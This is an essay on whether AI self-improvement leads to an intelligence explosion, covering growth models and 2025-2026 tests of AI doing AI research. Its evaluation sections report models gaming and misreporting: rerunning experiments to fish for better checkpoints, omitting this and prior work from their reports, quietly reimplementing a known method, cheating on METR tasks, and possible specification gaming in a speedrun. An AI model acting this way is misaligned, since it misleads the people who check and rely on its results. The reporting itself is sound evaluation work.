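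When the exponent is near 1, the kind of growth is very hard to identify early on. Exponents of 0.95, 1 and 1.05 give values of 2.65, 2.72 and 2.79 at time 1. At time 10 the values are about 3,300, 22,000 and one million, and the curve for 1.05 reaches its vertical asymptote at time 20. A forecaster with only early measurements would have to know the exponent to within a few percent to tell these curves apart.

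Ord doubts that anyone working with these models expects capability to become infinite, but the equation can still fit well over a wide range before other factors take over. Human population growth followed this pattern. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that over about a million years the population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to an exponent of 2. This is runaway growth in the mathematical sense, but the growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has fallen since.

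### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

In many of the recent models, the exponent comes from a theory of research that Charles Jones published in 1995, long before the work with Bloom. Jones allowed for two things that hold research back. People who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. They also find the easy ideas first, so the same amount of work brings smaller percentage gains later. With *L* researchers, the equation is

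d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

The constant *δ* is the productivity of a researcher. The power *λ* is at most 1, and a lower value means more duplication. The power *β* is positive, and a higher value means that finding ideas gets harder more quickly.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − *β*, which is always below 1, so growth slows. Jones suggested that economic growth continued anyway because better technology supported more people, some of whom became researchers.

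Machine researchers could multiply much faster. If they do all the work on a fixed amount of hardware *C*, their number *L* equals *C* × *A*, where *A* measures how efficiently software uses the hardware. Doubling that efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many researchers. Substituting *C* × *A* for *L* in Jones's equation raises the exponent on *A* to 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, because the additional researchers then more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

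For example, let *λ* be 0.8 and *β* be 0.5. When efficiency doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.8, or 1.74, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas multiplies it by 2^(−0.5), or 0.71. Each doubling of efficiency therefore raises the growth rate by 23 percent. If *β* is 1.2 instead, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 24 percent.

People who doubt that many machines can work well together are in effect arguing for a low *λ*. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) takes this position on "agent swarms", large numbers of AI agents that work in parallel. If *λ* were 0.2, doubling the number of agents would raise output by just 15 percent, and growth would accelerate only if *β* were below 0.2.

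Researchers use the letter *r* for two quantities, which makes their results easy to misread. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β*. Others use it for the ratio *λ*/*β*, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Both pass 1 when *λ* = *β*, but otherwise they can differ a great deal.

| *λ* | *β* | Returns exponent, 1 + *λ* − *β* | Returns ratio, *λ*/*β* |
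|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.67 |

A ratio of 3 sounds much more explosive than one of 1.6, yet here it goes with the lower exponent.

The ratio is easier to estimate. If a field has improved at a steady rate, its growing workforce must have just offset the increasing difficulty, so the ratio equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. This method gives a ratio of about five for chips and less than a third for the whole economy.

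### The case for acceleration

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this method to AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the amount of computing hardware stayed the same. They argued that better software alone might be enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Many skeptics had expected the slow work of designing and making chips to hold one back.

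One measure of software progress is how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls. OpenAI found that training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard took 44 times less computing power in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. It doubled every four to six months for translation, every four months for Go, and every 25 days for the video game Dota.

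Eth and Davidson gave the most weight to language models. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that the efficiency of training them doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training, such as better prompts and tools. An informal analysis found that the amount of text a model of given quality could process for a dollar had doubled every 3.6 months since late 2021. That figure probably overstates software progress, because cheaper hardware and lower profit margins also cut prices. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about six months for the efficiency of both training and running a model.

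They compared this with the growth in the number of human researchers in the field and concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster. In their model, that means a returns ratio above 1 and an accelerating loop. They thought the first systems able to automate AI development might produce much more capable ones within months.

This is evidence against the assumption that diminishing returns must dominate, but it is not conclusive, because Epoch AI's range for the doubling time ran from five to 14 months. If research effort had doubled every eight months, the ratio would be 1.6 with a five-month doubling time and 0.57 with a 14-month one.

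The number of researchers is also an incomplete measure of effort. Computing power for experiments grew quickly in the same years and probably contributed to the progress, so an estimate that credits all of the improvement to a growing workforce overstates the returns. Relying on the efficiency figures could instead understate the returns, because they leave out most gains in AI capabilities. Eth and Davidson thought those gains might be larger than the gains in efficiency.

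They considered two obstacles that the historical comparison doesn't settle. A fixed amount of hardware limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI may take months. They replied that more efficient software would speed up both. That helps as long as the software keeps improving, but assuming that it will improve indefinitely would be circular.

### More researchers and better researchers

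In a model with a single number for efficiency, enough weak researchers are equal to a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) illustrated the problem in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. According to the usual equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, found this implausible.

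Tadepalli therefore separated capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work that a given amount of computing power does on those tasks. Research requires many tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for neglecting another. If AI becomes more efficient but can still do only some of the tasks, the people doing the rest become the bottleneck. If it can do nearly all of them but is no more efficient, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, leaving less for each.

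In the model, efficiency gains alone can raise research output only so far. Under Tadepalli's assumption about how easily one task can replace another, AI that could do half the tasks would raise output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited computing power. If it could do 90 percent of them, the maximum would be about 370 times the human-only level. Automating the last few tasks is therefore very valuable, because leaving them to people would greatly limit output.

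To measure capability, Tadepalli used the "time horizon" calculated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. It had doubled every four to seven months. The returns ratio was 3.45 for capability, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both ratios have to exceed 1 for an explosion, which happened in 49 percent of simulations that drew every input at random from its plausible range.

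The rate of efficiency progress, on which published estimates differ about tenfold, accounts for 45 percent of this uncertainty, and all the other inputs together account for 24 percent. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. Eth and Davidson's conclusion therefore remains possible, but it depends heavily on this rate, the quantity they had found hardest to estimate.

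A ratio of 1.07 would also produce a slow start. In Tadepalli's model, doubling the total research done so far would, in the long run, raise the growth rate by only about 5 percent, so growth would accelerate but look almost exactly exponential for a long time.

The estimate for capability may be too high. As Ord points out, an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability at tasks like those in the test. A system could achieve that and still lack creativity or the ability to learn continually. But since efficiency was the lower of the two ratios in 80 percent of the simulations, a modest error in the capability figure would often leave the outcome unchanged. More seriously, the model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers and omits the power they need for experiments and for training new systems, the obstacles Eth and Davidson had identified.

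### Why a true asymptote needs ever shorter cycles

Jones, Tadepalli, and Eth and Davidson all use equations in which capability changes continuously. But researchers have to design, train and test a system before it can help with the next one. Ord showed in August 2026 that this delay changes which kinds of growth are possible.

Suppose an AI system's capability increases in each cycle by the square of its current value. If this growth were continuous, capability would become infinite at a finite time. In separate cycles, a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and then more than ten trillion. This is far faster than exponential growth, but every value is finite. If each cycle takes three months, only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period, so capability never reaches infinity.

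Progressively shorter cycles can produce an asymptote even with small gains. If a system gains one point per cycle, and the cycles last one month, half a month, a quarter of a month and so on, infinitely many cycles fit into two months, and capability passes every finite level by then.

Ord proved that an asymptote requires both of two conditions:

1. The lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite time.
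2. The gains from all the cycles add up to an infinite total.

Neither can make up for a failure of the other. The cycles must also shrink fast enough. If they last one month, half a month, a third of a month and so on, the total time grows without limit, for the same reason that the sum of Yampolskiy's shrinking gains did. Such cycles never produce an asymptote, however large their gains.

Ord thinks the length of an improvement cycle is very unlikely to approach zero. Developing a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips could take decades, and improving the main training of a language model takes months. An AI system can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but without changes to the model itself those improvements would probably soon run out. The continuous equations have no minimum cycle time, and Tadepalli's proof that the conditions for acceleration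 also guarantee an asymptote depends on that omission.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats delay as a separate quantity, alongside the gain from better AI and the rate at which further progress becomes harder. It allows for some of the gain to be lost, since a better model helps research only if the whole development process can use it.

Ord finds it plausible that progress would first be exponential at a human pace, then speed up as machines shortened the cycles. It would become exponential again at a machine pace once the cycles could shrink no further, and finally level off near some ceiling. Modis and Kurzweil had argued over whether growth would end in an S-curve. In Ord's scenario it would, but with a phase of runaway growth in the middle.

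This result rules out very little of what worried skeptics. In the example of squared gains, a system goes from 1 to ten trillion in six three-month cycles. Ord stresses that even a constant tenfold speedup would bring a decade of ordinary progress every year and could be dangerous.

Ord also clarified the problem of scale behind Felten's dispute over chess ratings. Whether progress is linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. But changing from a quantity to its logarithm cannot create or remove a vertical asymptote, because if one grows without limit by a certain date, so does the other. The choice of scale matters more when one measure has a maximum. For example, the average time between a machine's errors can go to infinity because its accuracy has reached 100 percent.

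Measurements over a limited period cannot prove or rule out a future asymptote. If monthly growth rose from 10 percent to 20 and then 30, the simple equation would suggest an exponent above 1 and therefore an asymptote. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten points a month, capability would accelerate forever without reaching an asymptote. Ord still counts such acceleration as some evidence for an explosion, and recommends that AI companies report how long their development cycles take.

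### Is the loop strong enough now?

In 2014, Naam had assumed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) used data from AI companies and recent growth models. He accepted that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expected AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology. But he estimated from the best current data that this feedback loop would have to be about five to ten times as strong to sustain itself.

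His chart of the loop's strength links to a model from the Elasticity Institute, a group of economists. Their calculation, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), adds up two effects of better algorithms on the discovery of further ones. The direct effect is that earlier discoveries can make the next ones harder or easier to find. The other is a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds algorithms faster.

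Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. In a hypothetical example, if 1 percent better algorithms directly raise the rate of discovery by 0.7 percent, the direct effect is 0.7. If they also raise AI capability by 0.5 percent, and each percent of capability speeds up discovery by 0.4 percent, the loop adds 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, for a total of 0.9. Growth keeps accelerating on its own only if the total exceeds 1, so in this example it would slow down. The total is Ord's returns exponent.

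The calculation assumes that the number of human researchers and the computing power for training stay fixed. It measures capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Cunningham and colleagues found that a rise of one point on this index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that the actual gain has been about 9 percent since coding agents became available.

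They therefore agree with Naam that the loop is currently too weak, but by their figures it would need to be only about 1.7 times as strong, not five to ten times as Naam says. With a threshold of 15 percent, Naam's range would mean that each point raises productivity by only 1.5 to 3 percent. Naam may be closer if engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, or if faster coding leaves the rest of research almost as slow as before. Naam argues that data from OpenAI show how weak the loop is, and Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes that evidence as showing that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.

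A loop at 60 percent of the required strength might reach the threshold soon, whereas one at 10 or 20 percent has much further to go. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough and think the gain from each point has been increasing. Whatever the present strength, Tadepalli's rising ceiling shows that an estimate of it is a weak guide to what happens after AI can do most research tasks.

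Their model could also overstate the acceleration, because a shortage of people, data or computing power may weaken the loop. They add that AI might become very good at finding more efficient algorithms without improving as much at other work. Algorithmic efficiency could then improve at an accelerating rate with limited effects on the world.

Naam separately argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. Noah Smith reports similar findings by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it had become more expensive, and their own model suggested that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find.

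Noah Smith, who published Naam's post on his blog, is undecided about an intelligence explosion. He wrote in his introduction that the case "necessarily rests on a lot of assumptions". He doubted that the answer matters much in practice, because he expected AI to look godlike by 2040 with or without an explosion. Naam acknowledged that he could be wrong, since forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

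The claim that progress shows no sign of accelerating has been challenged more than any other since September. In November 2026, METR published a report on research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR estimated Anthropic had made as much progress in a year as would previously have taken two. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

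Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report, removed the evidence that METR had found most useful, and was about to sell shares to the public. The report also relies on Anthropic's internal index of capability, so outsiders cannot easily check it. Even if the estimate is right, a doubling of the pace does not show that the loop sustains itself. Any of these models would predict some speedup when AI takes over a growing share of the work. Anthropic's experience does not provide the harder test of whether progress would keep accelerating without more people or computing power.

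The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenges the use of present trends altogether. In an essay that Noah Smith quotes, he compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research will see a similar leap because its results can also be checked and practiced on thousands of times. If he is right, a self-improvement loop that measures as weak this year could be strong the next. But checking a proof takes little compute, while a new training method may need a long and expensive run before anyone knows whether it works at full scale. Patel also grants, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that today's models lack some basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity.

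## Tests of whether AI can do AI research, 2025 to 2026

Researchers can check Patel's prediction of a leap by giving AI systems AI research to do. Such tests bear more directly than any growth equation on the second premise, that improvement sustains itself past a certain level. Improvement can sustain itself only if AI can do the work that improves AI. As long as people have to do an essential part of that work, progress depends on how fast they do it.

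Epoch AI lists more than sixty AI research tasks in six categories, each rated from 0 to 5 for how much of it current AI automates. The work can be divided more roughly into writing code, running experiments and inventing new methods. Researchers can usually check code by running tests, and they can judge an experiment that aims to make training faster by timing the training. They have no such test for a new idea at the start, and may need months to find out whether it was worth pursuing.

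### Code and experiments

AI has made the most progress in writing code. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a newsletter that AI could already automate a major component of AI research. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives a score of 93.9 percent for Claude Mythos Preview on SWE-bench, a standard set of programming problems. Clark also wrote that the vast majority of people at leading labs now program entirely through AI systems.

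According to OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the company's agents completed 46 percent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model. So even in programming, some of the work a lab depends on still needs people.

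AI is also getting better at experiments with a measurable goal. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The two models were released only about four months apart. The pilot compared only these models with each other, so it does not show how much either helps people compared with working without AI.

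Some newer systems do more than adjust settings. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas. However, Fable's fastest result may involve specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

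If AI were speeding up the search for better algorithms in general, public data might show it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examines whether progress in several fields changed speed around January 2026. METR found that reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply and that mathematics had probably sped up, but it found no clear change in seven data series on the efficiency of algorithms. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year on fixed hardware since 2013, and none of the gain is credited to AI. In a contest to train a small language model quickly, AI contributed five improvements, which account for a fairly small share of the roughly 700-fold reduction in training time since 2019.

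METR finds this somewhat puzzling and thinks labs may be keeping their discoveries to themselves. The labs have announced a few. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 percent, and OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with work that made text generation more than 15 percent more efficient. These savings are useful, but a lab could make many like them without achieving recursive self-improvement.

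### Inventing a method

In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported the first results of a test of invention that Epoch AI calls InnovationEval. Owen and Bye chose a recent discovery that the models had never seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model got a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips that train AI, but no internet access. It had to think of a new technique, program it, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

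On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement. However, its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

The models' own accounts were more favorable. Both had rerun nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average be about 1.5 points too high. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report omitted them. Both reports also understated the earlier work behind their methods. Such reports are misleading, and they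 slow the loop because people have to recheck every result.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, without mentioning that it had done so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but stopped after several failed experiments. In a separate run, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result.

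The test covers a single discovery, one that worked. Most human ideas for new training methods fail, and a human team starting with the same 3,000 hours might have failed too. The models that knew the answer did not have to find an idea that works, so their results suggest that carrying out an idea is still difficult in itself, even though programming is the part of research where AI is strongest.

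In 2025, other researchers submitted three papers written by a system called AI Scientist-v2 for peer review at a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider this weak evidence in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and publicize only the successes.

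Kirgis and colleagues instead took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave them to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, separate GPU credits, and web access. The original authors, who had worked on the same questions for months, then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

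The agent had proposed ideas much like the authors' own. It then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. In both projects it abandoned its most ambitious goals within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course, and left more than half of its model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticized a draft, it added caveats instead of redesigning the study. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

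Two papers are a small sample, and authors who know they are grading a machine's work may prefer their own approach. But bias probably does not explain the rejections, because the AI reviewers also never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The result may also be out of date, since Anthropic has released several stronger models after Opus 4.8.

### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and security tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve to the AI system's results on tasks of different lengths. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon does not mean that a system works for two hours or can do every two-hour job. The tasks are self-contained and have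 clear success criteria, and the people timed are new to them, like a freelancer on the first day.

Horizons have grown faster than close observers expected. In January 2026 the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, expected it to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) called the forecast much too conservative. But the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks.

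By the middle of the year, METR was having difficulty measuring how long a task AI could complete. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these estimates reliable.

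In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Progress on tasks that a computer can check remained exponential in some areas, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing a report in MIT Technology Review, says that models had to design new evaluations of AI and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found a similar shortfall at Epoch AI, where none of six models met the organization's standard for an employee on real tasks from its own work.

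In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that extrapolating METR's chart badly misleads people about research. He used data on work inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that agents there can complete 80 percent of the time. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gave 26.7 hours for the most advanced models in September, but Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast.

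This is a strong warning against treating benchmark hours as hours of real work. METR gives the same warning and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. But the 80 percent standard makes the gap look especially large. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, which suggests they are useful for more than 12-minute tasks. Occasional failures on short tasks are enough to reduce the 80 percent horizon to minutes. If a fifth of the jobs that people give agents are impossible or too vaguely described, no system could reach 80 percent at any task length. Naam acknowledges the objection about impossible tasks in the replies to his post.

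### What the companies' own data measure

The companies building these systems are more optimistic. In June 2026, Anthropic published the report *When AI Builds Itself*, which Kirgis and colleagues cite as a sign that leading labs now work on the assumption that AI will soon do AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

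Much of the internal evidence measures activity. OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in August, according to Fortune (2026). A lab could triple that figure with little effect on how fast its models improve. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind such figures because research has many possible bottlenecks and people still choose the priorities. In November the company published a second set of data, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), which included lines of code changed, the number of experiments and an index of model capability. Of these, only the index shows directly whether better models are arriving sooner.

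Anthropic has also surveyed its staff about how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed the survey behind the company's February risk report and thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR had previously found that people are poorly calibrated when they answer such questions.

METR's later study of Anthropic had better data. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews, and examined benchmark results, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and notes that METR took no payment. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that other ways of analyzing the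 benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it removed much of the evidence to protect information that could help other AI developers.

The doubling applies to well-specified tasks, so it does not conflict with the failures in the tests of invention. Engineers who get their code written and their experiments run much sooner can make faster progress with the ideas they already have. METR (2026) similarly found Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks that a computer can check. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this.

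### Whether computing power would hold back an automated lab

Even if AI learned to do all the work of AI research, and a lab could run a thousand times as many researchers as it employs today, the AI researchers would still have to test their ideas on a limited number of chips. They would also need chips to run on. Some of OpenAI's researchers already run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents, according to Udinmwen.

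The outcome depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *L* is the number of researchers and *K* the computing power for experiments, both relative to today and equally important at the start, research output is

*Y* = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *K*. The table shows research output when *K* stays fixed.

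| Researchers | Poor substitutes (*σ* = 0.5) | Intermediate (*σ* = 1) | Good substitutes (*σ* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times as many | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1 million times as many | 2.0 | 1,000 | About 250,000 |

If researchers are poor substitutes for experiments, a workforce of any size can at most double output, but if they are good substitutes, fixed computing power barely matters. Nobody has reliable evidence about which is the case. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, asked how much a million AIs better than the best human researchers would accelerate progress. They concluded that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

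The case for a bottleneck is strongest for methods that matter only at full scale. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which agents tried to train a small language model faster. Each run used eight advanced GPUs for up to eight days, a maximum of about 1,500 GPU-hours. Kirgis and colleagues list this among the experiments in which agents beat a human baseline. A lab could not repeat 153 such searches on its largest model, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

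An automated lab with better judgment could also get more from the same hardware by wasting less, until it had no waste left to cut. The agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues left much of its budget unspent, and the models in Epoch AI's test spent some of theirs on reruns that produced no new information. In both cases, poor judgment did more harm than a shortage of chips. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, though Anthropic has kept adding computing power.

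### Results that would count for or against the skeptics

The skeptics' case would be much weaker if AI systems repeatedly found methods that matched recent human ones they had not been exposed to, and if those methods also worked when other people tested them on larger models. A single success could be luck. Progress that kept accelerating at a lab with constant staff and computing power would be even stronger evidence. Companies are unlikely to keep their computing power fixed for an experiment, but METR's pilot suggests a substitute. Researchers could randomly assign teams to older or newer models, give them equal computing power, and have them work on open questions for months.

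The skeptics' case would be strongest if scores on checkable tasks kept rising through several more generations of models while scores on tests of invention barely moved. The failures so far are too recent to show that. Owen and Bye think current models did far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have, and Cotra's forecast was out of date within two months. Skeptics could be right about the loop even if AI matched human inventors, provided that the difficulty of finding new methods rose fast enough to offset the larger machine workforce.

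## Forecasts by skeptics and believers checked against events

Many older forecasts can now be checked against what machines do, because most of them describe what machines would or would not be able to do, sometimes by a stated date. Forecasts of runaway growth are harder to check. If a machine proves a famous theorem, that demonstrates an ability, but it doesn't show whether each later machine will arrive sooner than the last without more people or computing power.

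### The brain and protein folding

Allen and Greaves argued in 2011 that human-level software would require a deep understanding of the brain, a working copy of one, or an equally difficult advance in AI. Engineers later built large language models by training networks to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, without a theory of the brain to guide them. A Google team working on translation introduced the transformer, the network design behind most of these models, in 2017. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *LLMs and self-referentiality* that AI now outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are well-defined enough to judge.

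Others had also expected a theory of the mind to come first. As Aaronson recalls, many readers of Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) concluded that the secret of intelligence was self-reference, the ability of a system to represent itself. Penrose thought self-reference was just as important, but he used it to argue that no computer program could match a human mind. Engineers did not build self-reference into today's models, yet the models can discuss themselves, and Gödel's theorem, better than most people can.

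Neuroscience has moved about as slowly as Allen and Greaves expected. In October 2024 researchers published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. The complexity brake may therefore be real, but it slowed an approach to AI that engineers did not use. Kurzweil was wrong to expect a detailed model of the whole human brain by 2027, since nobody is close to one with one year left. Allen and Greaves's forecast that there would be no singularity by 2045 is still open, and it could prove correct for reasons other than the complexity brake.

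Naam's example of protein folding failed in a similar way. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In a 2014 passage that Gwern quotes, Naam wrote that some important cases of folding are exponentially difficult, and suggested that boosting intelligence might be too. In 2020, Google DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organizers considered a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement. By July 2022, DeepMind had released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

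Naam was right that simulating the physics is very hard, but AlphaFold 2 avoids the simulation by learning from roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out over several decades and by comparing related proteins. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together in different species, they probably touch when the chain folds. Natural proteins are also easier to predict than the worst cases, because evolution has favored chains that fold reliably. The example shows that one method can be hopelessly slow while another gets nearly the same answer quickly. But AlphaFold 2 needed those decades of laboratory results, which gives some support to the view that experiments will limit what machines can do.

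### Hard mathematics

In 2018, Myhrvold expected that people who could make progress on very hard problems would not run out of work. The mathematical results of 2026 are the most severe test so far of any skeptic's forecast. Several came with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down by developing infinite speeds. In September OpenAI published a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, put the computing cost at $15 million or more and doubted that anybody had yet read and understood all 166 pages. People supplied the general strategy, which the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had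 pioneered. Another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had been pursuing it with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and he and OpenAI disagree about how much OpenAI owed to his work with Alpöge. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of breakdown with no outside force, and Terence Tao described it on his blog that month.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number *x* had an independent chance of 1/ln(*x*) of being prime, there would be about 78,628 primes below a million. The actual number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate never gets much larger than the square root of the range, which is 1,000 for a range of a million. On November 20, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove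 the hypothesis in a more general form. Someone at dinner the evening before had asked Aaronson whether such a proof was still several years away, and he had answered that nobody could be sure of such things anymore. Williams (2026) says in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that others have since verified the proof independently.

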